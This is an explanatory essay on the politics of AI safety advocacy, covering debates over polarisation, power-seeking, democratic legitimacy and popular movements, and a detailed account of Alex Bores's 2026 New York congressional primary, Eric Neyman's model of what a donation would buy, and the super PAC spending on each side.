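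The most pessimistic reply was a later review on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. The reviewer thought *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* had its facts right but was "basically irrelevant" to what advocates should do, and deserved a score of zero. The reviewer argued that American voters are so thoroughly sorted into two parties that any issue they care about will become partisan unless the electoral system changes. On this view, advocates face a trade-off however tactful they are, because they need public attention to pass laws and public attention brings polarisation.

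Climate change is the usual example of polarisation. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the same forum, notes that the issue polarised even though climate campaigners had a message for everyone, about saving the planet for our children. Industries that would have lost money spent billions over decades making the issue look left-wing, and campaigners helped them by taking up other left-wing causes. The essay concludes that AI safety advocates can resist polarisation by cultivating champions in both parties and keeping quiet about everything except AI. Some of its readers instead wanted an alliance with the left, which already distrusts AI companies. The climate case supports the claim that opponents push for polarisation, but it can't show whether more disciplined campaigners would have prevented it.

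### What evidence would decide between them

If Ngo is right that people react to the advocates' power, then a law backed by effective altruists should meet more resistance than an equally costly law backed by someone else. The cases so far suggest that the cost to industry matters more. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination did not come from the AI safety movement, but it was the only state law that Trump's executive order of December 2025 named. Companies also opposed SB 53 less than SB 1047, because SB 53 required less of them. Neither comparison isolates the effect of who backed the law, since Colorado's law affects many more companies than SB 53 does, and SB 53 did not have SB 1047's most controversial sponsor.

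Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment that shows legislative staff or voters the same bill with different backers, such as an effective altruist foundation, a union or a parents' group, and compares how many support it. A large difference would support Ngo's argument. If the backers made no difference, advocates could worry less about their image and more about the content of their bills.

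The movement to accelerate AI is harder to use as evidence. Ngo believes that attacks on open-source models turned a loose collection of online enthusiasts into a political force. One of his critics replied that people who want the fastest possible progress would have fought any serious regulation. Deciding between these explanations would require finding out whether the movement's donors and lobbyists became active after proposals to restrict open models in particular, or after regulation of any kind. The response to SB 1047 is hard to interpret because many of the bill's opponents saw it as both a restriction on open models and a broader regulation of AI.

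Researchers can test the reviewer's claim about polarisation more easily, by repeatedly asking Democrats and Republicans the same questions as public attention to AI grows. Early evidence is against the claim. Almost every senator voted to remove the ban on state AI laws, and prominent Republicans, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis, have called for limits on the industry. But climate change took many years to become a partisan issue, so it is too early to rule out the same for AI.

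### "Gain power now, do good later"

Ngo was concerned with how outsiders react to people who seek power. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is at least as worried about how those people's own reasoning affects them. In *Galaxy brain resistance*, Buterin (2025) asks how hard it is to abuse a style of argument to justify something you had already decided to do. He compares this to falsifiability in science, because an argument that can justify anything gives you no reason to believe its conclusion.

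"Gain power now, do good later" does badly on this test. Power helps with any goal, so gaining it always seems to come first. Because the good is supposed to come later, nothing the person does in the meantime can show that the plan has failed. An ambitious careerist and a sincere reformer can take the same job, flatter the same donors and give the same explanation. Buterin adds that values drift, so people who eventually gain power may no longer want to do what they promised.

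An example with invented numbers shows how much drift can matter. Suppose that each year a person has a 10% chance of losing their original aims. The chance that they still hold them after ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Waiting ten years to gain power is then worthwhile only if it would let them do almost three times as much good as they could do today. That may be realistic for a junior aide who could become a committee's staff director. But this calculation assumes that people who have drifted do nothing. If they instead do as much harm as they would otherwise have done good, the expected result is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 for each unit of power, so gaining more power makes the expected result worse.

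Ngo's account of OpenAI describes such drift. He joined partly because he thought he could influence the future of AI, and then found himself making excuses for conduct that contradicted the company's stated goals. Ngo says that when OpenAI's board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, several senior safety researchers pushed hard to bring him back because they feared losing their influence. In *What just happened?*, his 2026 series of posts, he argues that researchers who set out to make AI safe helped the three leading companies advance it in the name of safety. Some of his readers disagree because they think other people would have built the same systems with less care, and that the world is better off with one leading company, Anthropic, that takes the danger seriously.

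Nobody can rerun the past decade to settle this. Ngo's testimony also comes from a company whose employees could become rich if it succeeded. Legislators and civil servants don't have that incentive, but they have others, such as getting re-elected or staying on good terms with whoever controls appointments. An advocate who spends ten years in Washington might drift from their original goals simply by getting used to asking for less.

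A movement's aims can also change when its leadership does. *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, by the person who runs LessWrong, warns reformers against building up power that someone worse could take over. Effective altruism has no formal membership and no court or equivalent, its leaders change often, and it gives whoever gains influence in it access to a lot of money. The essay uses George Washington as its model because he gave up the presidency after two terms and left behind a system designed to survive bad successors. It asks people to work out beforehand how they would defend concentrated power from corruption, rather than to reject such power altogether.

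Buterin recommends holding firm principles that override clever arguments and avoiding incentives that distort one's thinking. He advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join companies that are speeding up the most advanced, fully autonomous AI. Readers of *What just happened?* argued about whether principles help. One thought that a rule becomes hard to abandon once a community has formed around it, whereas someone who only weighs consequences can always claim that new evidence has changed the answer. Another replied that people can choose convenient rules or reinterpret them. People who agree on integrity still disagree about whether it forbids working for an AI company. A rule against joining particular companies is much harder to reinterpret than a general commitment to integrity.

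### Limits an outsider could check

Keeping a promise is evidence that a group of advocates is principled only if principled groups are more likely to keep it than self-serving ones. Suppose an observer begins by thinking a group is equally likely to be either. She learns nothing from seeing it raise money, because both kinds of group do that. But suppose the group gives up something valuable because it promised to, and that 90% of principled groups would keep the promise but only 30% of self-serving ones. The odds move from 1:1 to 3:1, so she should now be 75% confident that the group is principled. If 90% of both kinds would keep the promise, as with a vague code of ethics, her confidence should stay at 50%.

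So a useful limit has to cost a self-serving group more than a principled one, and outsiders have to be able to see whether the group keeps it. These would qualify to different degrees:

| Limit | What a self-serving group would lose | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| No donor supplies more than a fixed share of the budget | Rapid growth from one fortune | Audited accounts |
| The group names all its large donors, including those the law lets it hide | Protection from awkward questions | Partly, since a donor can use an intermediary |
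| Leaders hold no stake in AI companies or in firms that would profit from regulation | Possibly millions of dollars | Sworn public declarations |
| The group supports the same rules for friendly companies as for hostile ones | Goodwill and donations from allies | Bills and lobbying records |
| Staff who help to design a regulator do not take jobs there for several years | Jobs and control | Public appointments |

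Some of the people involved have accepted limits of this kind. Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan, and Dustin Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares to his charity. Both acted after journalists or opponents had raised the conflict of interest, so their decisions are weaker evidence of good motives than an earlier promise would have been. A self-serving person might also give up money to protect a larger influence. But Hendrycks gave up a lot for someone who only wanted a better reputation, and he deserves some credit.

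Anthropic stated a limit in advance and later relaxed it. Its responsible scaling policy set out the safeguards it would need before continuing to develop or release more dangerous models. *Have we already lost?* points out that the company has since made the policy much less strict, and Time magazine reported in February 2026 that it had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as competitors who had made no comparable promise. Still, a promise is weak evidence of future restraint if whoever made it can rewrite it alone. Because the policy was public, outsiders could at least notice the change.

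Ngo proposed a stricter test in 2026, when Paul Christiano, the researcher who had advised Britain's taskforce, joined OpenAI's board. Ngo expected Christiano mainly to help the company deflect criticism unless he firmly committed to openness and showed that he was willing to be fired for it. People in government could make the same kind of promise by saying beforehand what would make them resign. Voters can remove elected officials but not fellows or advisers, so a voluntary promise would tell us more about the fellows and advisers.

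### The democratic objection

Advocates could keep all these promises and still face the objection that they have no right to so much influence. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, made this objection to their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). The paper argues that the field's dominant approach depends on moral views that few people hold, such as the view that we should care enormously about vast numbers of people who might live in the distant future. It argues that a small group with those views decides which dangers count and what everyone else should sacrifice to avoid them. It also says that most of the field's money comes from a few donors, which discourages researchers from criticising the approach. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to include more kinds of people and to submit important choices to democratic procedures.

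Political theorists have long had similar worries about philanthropy. Rob Reich, in *Just Giving* (2018), describes large foundations as an exercise of power by the rich that neither voters nor customers can punish. American taxpayers subsidise this power because gifts to charities are tax-deductible. Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that even a beneficial gift can undermine equality between citizens if it lets the donor decide what is good for them. Reich nevertheless defends foundations that pay for risky, long-term experiments and then leave the public to decide whether to adopt the results. This defence applies well to a foundation that funds research into how to test AI models, but poorly to one that pays the aide who decides whether to recommend those tests to a senator.

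The best reply is that the public didn't vote to take on the risk either. A few executives are deciding how fast to build systems they themselves describe as dangerous, and they would keep making that decision if the advocates withdrew. Advocates can only propose AI safety laws, which elected legislators then accept or reject. The public also seems to support the advocates, judging by the poll on SB 1047 in California.

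This reply justifies a public campaign for a public bill, where opponents can answer and voters can blame the sponsor. It does much less to justify influence that voters don't know about, such as undisclosed funding for government staff. People can also support a law for different reasons than those who wrote it. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Advocates can fairly claim that most people want AI companies regulated, but not that they have a mandate for everything they believe would prevent extinction.

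A citizens' assembly could narrow this gap. If randomly chosen people heard from both sides over several weekends and then asked for strict limits on the most advanced models, advocates would have a better claim to speak for the public than any poll could give them. If the members decided that other problems mattered more, advocates would have to take that seriously too.

### The case for moving money into advocacy

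AI safety advocates could also answer the objection by spending less on influencing officials privately and more on persuading people openly. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, argued for part of this in seven posts in 2025. According to the summary in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated in the third post that the field had three researchers for every advocate, and he thought it should have three advocates for every researcher.

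In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe (2025) argues that AI developers' incentives need a political remedy because more research will not change them. An executive who releases a model early gets a large share of the profit and glory, while strangers bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. The same incentives once led companies to sell cars without seat belts and children's pyjamas that caught fire. Before deploying a billion-dollar model, Green-Lowe wants developers to consult at least one other party, such as an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, or an employee with legal protection for speaking up. He thinks we can tell that this is better than nothing without knowing when superintelligence will arrive.

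Green-Lowe considers three reasons to wait: nobody is sure which policies will help, advocates haven't learned how to win, and they lack experienced politicians. He answers that the best policies are already good enough, that lobbying for them makes them more likely to pass, and that money and flexibility would solve the recruitment problem. He accepts that a field should propose more ideas than it drafts. But he thinks proposing an idea should be quick, and he complains that the community may spend five to ten times as long proposing ideas as drafting them. This leaves what he calls "orphaned" policies, which nobody has drafted in detail or promoted.

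Green-Lowe's case depends on how much research matters relative to advocacy, as a simple model shows. Suppose the chance of a good law is proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by the number of advocates. Splitting 400 people into 300 researchers and 100 advocates gives a product of 30,000, while an even split gives 40,000, which is a third better. But if research matters three times as much as advocacy, so that we cube the number of researchers before multiplying, the 300 to 100 split is the best one. Green-Lowe gives good reasons to think that research matters less than it once did, but his preferred ratio requires it to matter less than advocacy, and he doesn't show that it does.

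Failed research usually wastes money, while failed advocacy can make AI safety partisan or lock in a bad law. Green-Lowe responded to these risks by insisting on sponsors from both parties. He was raising money for his organisation when he wrote, and warned in *Please Donate to CAIP* that it would close within 30 days without new funding. It closed in 2025. He blamed funders, who in his view hire too many academic researchers and judge grants too informally. That explanation is convenient for him, but he could still be right that few grant-makers have worked in politics.

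### The case against a popular movement

CAIP lobbied openly, but it was still an insider organisation because it spoke to members of Congress and their staff. By the summer of 2025, other advocates wanted to go much further and recruit the public. Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator who has also warned against concentrated campaign spending, thought this would do more harm than good.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht expects a popular movement to drift away from its purpose. Few people will march because of a technical argument about losing control of AI, so organisers will have to appeal to people who worry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. Those people will commit to simple demands, but the right demands in AI policy keep changing. Leicht points out that a movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would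 now be demanding something unworkable. He compares such a movement to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one goal but could not transfer them to another. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. An AI safety movement has no such visible measure of extinction risk, so it will probably cling to old demands or adopt more popular ones that have little to do with safety.

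Leicht's second worry is that organisers will discredit support that already exists. He thinks senators rejected the ban on state AI laws because they believed the public anger was real. That anger reached them partly through conservatives such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and Senator Blackburn. A legislator who hears from 5,000 angry people cares less about their votes than about how many others feel the same. If a foundation turns out to have organised the calls, they are much weaker evidence of what everyone else thinks. According to Leicht, officials in the Trump administration were already watching where AI safety money came from and dismissing advice they could trace to the major funders.

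Leicht also expects the public to blame researchers and policy experts for whatever protesters do. Studies of other movements suggest that radicals can help moderates by making them look reasonable, if people can tell the two apart. That would be difficult with the same donors funding both. Leicht prefers small groups that speak for particular people on particular issues. His model is Encode, the youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047 and has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Artists could campaign on copyright, and unions on work.

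Leicht doesn't fully address a weakness in this alternative. He favours narrow groups partly because outsiders would not associate them mainly with AI safety, which protects other organisations when one gets into trouble. But if AI safety donors fund a group of artists because of extinction risk, and the group talks only about copyright, a journalist who discovers the funding would have a more newsworthy story than a protest. The groups would be safer if their members had started them and the donors were public.

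### The answers to Leicht

Alex McCoy, of Humans First, calls Leicht's position a kind of "anti-politics". He believes Congress will write its AI laws for whichever organised groups turn up, so if AI safety advocates stay away, their concerns will be left out. Leicht fears that a broad coalition would crowd out existential risk, but Transformer replies that the issue is already at the bottom of the public's list and may need allies to get into any law. John Sherman, a video producer turned campaigner, describes working with such allies as taking side roads to reach the destination.

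The defeat of SB 1047 gave supporters of a movement another argument. The bill was the moderate proposal that insiders had recommended, but the largest companies still fought it and Governor Newsom vetoed it. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded in 2026 that moderation had achieved nothing, and that advocates should make a pause in AI development politically plausible even if they eventually settle for less. This overlooks SB 53, which moderation helped achieve and Newsom signed a year after the veto. But SB 53 has no release ban, and a large movement might have made a stronger law possible.

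Both sides could cite events from early 2026. The San Francisco protest that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, so a popular movement hardly existed yet. The following month, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Sherman had earlier lost a job at the Center for AI Safety, a little over two weeks after it hired him, when people found a recording in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the wording, but this was the sort of embarrassment Leicht had predicted.

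It is much less clear that organising causes violence. The climate movement grew from a few worried scientists into a worldwide cause without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, and people who can channel their anger through a movement may be less likely to act alone. The alleged attacker could still have read about extinction if advocates had stayed silent, because the warnings were already public.

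Activists have also split, as Leicht predicted, though more over tone than policy. In 2026 PauseAI broke with the leaders of its American branch, objecting that they attacked people's character and alienated AI safety researchers who might yet support a pause. Ngo thought the opposite, that the community had let AI companies capture it by being too afraid to criticise anyone, and that judging people's character is part of holding them to account. In 2024 he had warned advocates about an "us versus them" mindset, and now he was telling them to be less afraid of conflict. The two positions are compatible, since people who crave influence may also be afraid to offend those who can give it to them, but it is hard to follow both at once.

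In 2026, organisers in Pittsburgh founded a coalition of Carnegie Mellon University's effective altruism group, two unions with about 1,000 members each, and the Pitt Democrats. The coalition openly seeks an international treaty on AI. Its member groups already existed for their own reasons before they were asked to take up the issue, which makes the coalition harder to dismiss as the creation of a distant donor. But it already includes a Democratic student group and no Republican one.

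## Alex Bores's 2026 campaign for Congress

Unlike Carrick Flynn, Alex Bores had a record in elected office and had written an AI safety law, New York's RAISE Act. He announced on 20 October 2025 that he was running for Congress in Manhattan, and narrowly lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state Assembly member. Outside groups spent about $40 million on the two men. Before they spent most of it, one of Bores's supporters published an unusually explicit estimate of what a donation to him would achieve, which we can now compare with what happened.

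### The district and the candidates

New York's 12th district runs from about 17th Street to 100th Street in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that whoever wins the primary is practically certain to win the seat. Jerrold Nadler, who had served in Congress since 1992, did not run again, and eight Democrats competed to replace him, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Micah Lasher began as the favourite. He had worked for Nadler, for Governor Kathy Hochul and for Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor, and all three supported him. Besides Lasher and Bores, the prominent candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer known for attacking President Trump.

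Bores, who was 35, had worked for Palantir, a data company that many Democrats dislike for its work with the immigration agency ICE. He said he had left because of the ICE work. He proposed independent safety tests for the most advanced AI models and emergency plans that might include a kill switch. In April 2026 he also proposed a tax on AI to compensate people who lose their jobs to it.

Lasher was not an ally of the AI companies either. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he wanted a national moratorium on building data centres, which Bores did not support.

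### Leading the Future

Leading the Future's main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that the group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in initial funding. It supports candidates who want light national rules for AI and opposes those who don't. Its affiliate Think Big works in Democratic races.

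Other donors include Brockman's wife Anna and the AI company Perplexity. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that the Brockmans give in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI claim to be staying out of the midterms. As a government contractor, Perplexity may not spend on federal elections, so it gave $100,000 through a technically separate entity.

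The founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies had used in 2024 to frighten politicians. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) lists Fairshake's main targets. Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman. All three lost, and other politicians presumably took this as a warning.

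In November 2025 Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Its spokesman Josh Vlasto, who also speaks for Fairshake, claimed that Bores was doing the bidding of the effective altruism movement. Bores told Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman". Leading the Future's advertisements attacked him over Palantir and the super PACs that supported him. The group apparently did not expect Manhattan Democrats to dislike his AI law.

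Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the super PAC was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws and might not exist without that support. If he is right, advocates provoked their own opposition. But OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had fought SB 1047 before Anthropic cautiously favoured it, so they would have had reasons to organise anyway.

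### Public First and Anthropic's money

Former Representatives Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First in late 2025 to help candidates of both parties who want stricter AI safeguards. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the network consists of Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation, and three super PACs: Public First, Defending Our Values (for Republicans), and Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats).

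Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and reporters assumed it would pay for campaign advertisements. Transformer later learned that Anthropic had forbidden this. Public First had benefited from the mistake, because politicians thought it could match Leading the Future. When Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million in July, after the primary, it said that neither gift could be used to influence an election. Anthropic also had a legal reason for the restriction, because it had won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and federal contractors may not contribute to federal campaigns, as Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* explains.

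The restriction on Anthropic's gift probably had less effect than it seems to. A 501(c)(4) organisation can usually put almost half of its spending into elections. If Anthropic pays for $20 million of public education, Public First Action may therefore spend nearly $20 million from other donors on campaigns, and those donors don't have to pay for the education.

Two smaller super PACs also supported Bores. DREAM NYC had raised $402,510 by the end of March, including $290,000 from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). You Can Push Back had one donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, who said that Leading the Future's attacks on Bores disgusted him.

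By the primary, AI company employees had also given more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that Anthropic's staff had given $186,000 by the end of March, and that people at several effective altruist organisations had also donated.

### Neyman's estimate of what a donation would buy

On the day Bores announced his campaign, Eric Neyman, who had written about political donations for several years, urged people worried about AI to donate to it. The supporter who calculated the price of a seat after Flynn's defeat had divided all the money by Flynn's chance of winning. Neyman instead considered the effect of one more donation, which would matter only if Bores was otherwise going to lose by very little.

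1. Neyman guessed that Lasher would get about 35% of the vote and Bores 25%, and simulated many elections around those averages. Bores lost by less than one percentage point in 1.45% of them. With 90,000 voters, 1,000 votes is slightly more than a point, so he put the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%.
2. He assumed that an additional $300 would win one more vote. An additional $300,000 would then win 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of victory by 1.6 percentage points, at about $190,000 per point.
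3. Money given in 2025 was worth twice as much because strong early fundraising attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. Launch-day money was worth two and a half times as much because campaigns announce their first-day totals. Erik Bottcher, a city council member then in the race, had raised $683,000 on his first day.
4. Donations might provoke Leading the Future into spending more against Bores, so Neyman took off 10%.

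The two results are

$300,000 ÷ 1.6 ÷ 2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $105,000 per percentage point in 2025, and

$300,000 ÷ 1.6 ÷ 2.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $85,000 on launch day.

On that basis, the maximum donation of $7,000 on launch day had about one chance in 1,200 of deciding the election. Half of it was for the general election, and the campaign would have to return that half if Bores lost the primary. Neyman still recommended giving the full amount because it would make the early totals look stronger.

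He reached the 10% by imagining an additional $1 million in donations. He thought the super PAC was 80% likely to attack Bores however little he raised, and that in this case the donations would make it spend $300,000 more. They would also add five percentage points to the chance of an attack, which would cost about $2 million. He counted a super PAC's dollar as a quarter as effective as an early donation. The expected damage is

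(0.80 × $300,000 + 0.05 × $2,000,000) ÷ 4 = $85,000,

or 8.5% of the $1 million, which he rounded up.

### What a victory would be worth

Neyman then estimated how much electing Bores would reduce existential risk:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

Neyman thought the risk would be five percentage points lower if the US government made wise decisions about AI rather than unwise ones. He estimated that Congress has about a tenth of the government's influence over AI, and that having Bores there would make Congress 2% better on the issue. Bores might direct spending towards safety research, improve other members' bills, or one day sponsor a federal version of SB 1047. Neyman multiplied these estimates, then doubled the result because he expected half of Bores's influence to come from higher office. He thought that Bores, if elected, would have a 4% chance of becoming a senator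 and the same chance of joining the cabinet.

Combining the two estimates makes the donation look astonishingly good. One percentage point of a 1 in 5,000 reduction is 1 in 500,000. If the catastrophe would otherwise kill all eight billion people, $85,000 saves 16,000 lives in expectation, at about $5 each. GiveWell's estimate for bednets is about a thousand times higher. But almost everything in the calculation is a guess:

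| Input | Neyman's value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Voters in the primary | 90,000 | Measured in earlier primaries |
| Chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% | Calculated from guessed vote shares |
| Cost of one more vote | $300 | Experts' casual figures, tripled for Manhattan |
| Value of early money | 2 or 2.5 times | Political operatives' opinions, taking the lower end |
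| Discount for provoked opposition | 10% | Guess |
| Risk that depends on US government decisions | 5 percentage points | Guess |
| Share that depends on Congress | 10% | Guess |
| Improvement in Congress if Bores wins | 2% | Guess |
| Multiplier for later offices | 2 | Guess |

If three of these guesses are each ten times too favourable, the advantage over bednets disappears. Neyman acknowledged this and invited readers to substitute their own numbers.

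The estimate also depends on what Lasher would do if elected. Neyman expected Bores to be perhaps the only member of Congress who put AI safety first. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act but has other priorities, so he would not fill that role. But if he would do 80% as much for AI safety as Bores, the benefit of electing Bores falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 25,000.

One reader feared that Bores might do harm by resisting a ban on advanced AI that an ordinary Democrat would accept, because Bores had presented safety rules as good for innovation. Someone who thinks only a ban would prevent a catastrophe therefore had less reason to donate than someone who wants transparency and testing.

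Neyman also compared donating to Bores with funding fellowships. He guessed that creating one additional career in AI governance costs $500,000 to $1 million, since some fellows would have entered the field anyway. At his launch-day price, raising Bores's chance of winning by 100 percentage points would cost $8.5 million, which could create about ten such careers. He thought having Bores in Congress was probably worth substantially more than those ten careers, though perhaps less than ten times as much.

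### Dickens's replication

Michael Dickens, who also writes about effective giving, rebuilt the election half of the model. He found its structure reasonable but thought single numbers hid too much uncertainty, so he replaced most of them with ranges. His 50% interval for the cost of a percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000, meaning he thought the true figure was equally likely to be inside or outside that range. Neyman's 50% interval for launch day was $40,000 to $170,000.

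Most of the additional width comes from uncertainty about the cost of a vote. Dickens spent 15 minutes on research about campaign spending and concluded that $300 per vote was plausible, but the middle half of his range still covered a factor of ten. He thought another five to ten hours of work could narrow it. He also noticed that only 45,000 people had voted in the district's 2018 primary and 17,000 in 2016, so turnout was also less certain than it looked. The 10% discount seemed too low to him, but he had no evidence for a better figure.

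Super PACs can advertise directly for or against particular candidates, and this is their main activity. Dickens made one legal mistake when he wrote that they can pay for advertisements but cannot do this. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), a federal form, names Bores and has boxes for supporting or opposing a candidate. Dickens was still right that a super PAC's money is worth less than a direct donation, since super PACs pay more for airtime and can't coordinate with the campaign.

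### The career cost of donating

The government publishes the names and employers of people who give a candidate more than $200. Neyman warned that the Trump administration had applied loyalty tests to some job applicants and might reject people who had given to Democrats. For someone who might do more good as an official than as a donor, this risk could outweigh the benefit of donating.

Neyman's rule for deciding whether to donate uses *p*, the chance that you will seek a federal job, and *r*, the good you would do in it as a fraction of the good of electing Bores. He put the chance of an administration that discriminates based on donations at 50%. Under such an administration, he thought a donation would keep a technical researcher from getting the job 20% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × *p* × *r*, or 0.1*pr*. He assumed that people who give to Bores will also give to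 similar candidates later, and valued all those gifts together at 0.2% of a Bores victory. Under his rule, technical researchers should therefore donate if *pr* is below 2%. Policy researchers face closer scrutiny, so he halved their threshold to 1%.

He thought *pr* was at most about 0.3% for a typical technical researcher and concluded that such a person should donate. He thought someone at a Washington think tank who hopes for a government job probably should not. For most people working on AI safety or policy who had not recently donated to Democrats, he considered $250 the worst amount to give, because it leaves the same public record as a large donation and does very little good.

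A reader called this paranoid, arguing that nobody looks up donations and that JD Vance became vice president after calling Trump an idiot. Others answered that the federal government is not an ordinary employer. Neither side had data on rejected applicants. But the people with the most to lose are those whom fellowship programmes want to place in government, so persuading them all to donate could weaken another route to influence.

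Bores's rivals used his outside support to argue that he was beholden to billionaires. City & State (2026) reported that current or former Palantir employees had made 5% of his donations from within the district, and that he was still raising money in California, with a fundraiser in San Francisco. His spokeswoman said he had to raise money wherever he could because of the attacks.

### How the attacks changed the race

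Neyman had expected Bores to talk little about AI, since few voters cared about it. After Leading the Future attacked him, Bores arguably made AI his main issue, and national newspapers wrote about the billionaires trying to stop him. By the time Neyman posted *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* in April 2026, the super PAC had spent about $2.5 million against Bores. Neyman had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, partly because he thought the attacks had helped Bores.

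He had also become less optimistic about donations. A gift of $3,500 would now win about five votes, compared with twelve in his original estimate, which raises the price of a vote from $300 to $700. The race looked closer, which made each vote more valuable by a factor of about 1.5. But so many others were spending that each dollar did less, by a factor of about 2.5. Without the bonus for early money, one percentage point now cost

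$190,000 × 2.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ $320,000,

about three times what it had cost in late 2025. Donations to Bores were still the best Neyman knew of.

Polls disagreed about whether Bores was leading. In March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported one poll from each network, both of which had an interest in the result. Public First's poll put Bores first with 20%, while Leading the Future's gave him 11%, well behind Schlossberg. An independent poll in April had him losing by nine points. Polls in May put the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead.

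### The result and the money

With most of the votes counted, Lasher had about 39% and Bores about 35%. If turnout was close to the 90,000 that Neyman assumed, Bores lost by roughly 3,600 votes. Flynn had lost by 18 points, with about $13 million of outside money supporting him and very little supporting his rival. Bores had more outside money supporting him than Flynn did, but also far more opposing him, so his record in the legislature probably partly explains why he lost by a smaller margin.

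Most published totals leave out committees that were not obviously about AI. The fullest figures come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* and from City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026):

| Committee | Main source of money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First Action | For Bores | over $13 million |
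| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to effective altruism | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Nuestro PAC | Latino political groups | Against Lasher | over $3 million |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | over $8 million |
| Stand for New York | Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | about $10 million |

The first three rows add up to Transformer's total of more than $19 million for Bores. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* gives just over $18 million because it counts only about $12 million from Public First. A total of $15 million is consistent with counting Public First and Larsen but not DREAM NYC, or with a count from a few days before the vote. Sources agree that Leading the Future spent about $8 million.

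Rogelberg adds up the AI groups' spending and misleadingly describes the $27 million total as a fight between two companies. The Brockmans gave their own money, Anthropic's gift couldn't be used on the race, and Larsen made his fortune in crypto.

Nuestro PAC's motive is the least understood. It exists to support Latino interests, but no leading candidate in the race was Latino. City & State noted that one of the PAC's donors had recently received a large gift from a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and suggested that AI might be the reason for the PAC's involvement. Nobody has confirmed this. The PAC's attacks on Lasher brought spending in Bores's favour to about $22 million, compared with $18 million in Lasher's.

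Much of the money spent in support of Bores came very late. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, AI groups had spent $5.5 million for him and $4.2 million against him by 4 June. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) puts the PAC's total at $3.9 million as of 9 June, so the PAC spent more than $9 million in the final two weeks.

### How the estimate compares with the outcome

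The result doesn't show whether Neyman's 1.6% estimate was right, since he expected donations to make no difference about 98% of the time. He was right that Lasher would probably win, but he underestimated Bores, who got ten points more than the 25% Neyman had guessed. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% in November, when Leading the Future entered the race, to 31% the day before the vote. Lasher's rose too, from 61% to 68%, so much of Bores's gain came from a fall in other candidates' chances.

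The late spending for Bores seems to have achieved little. He was roughly level with Lasher in the May polls and lost by four points after his supporters had spent another $13 million or more. Lasher's supporters were also spending heavily in June, so Bores might have lost by more without the late spending. But any votes it won him almost certainly cost far more than $300 each.

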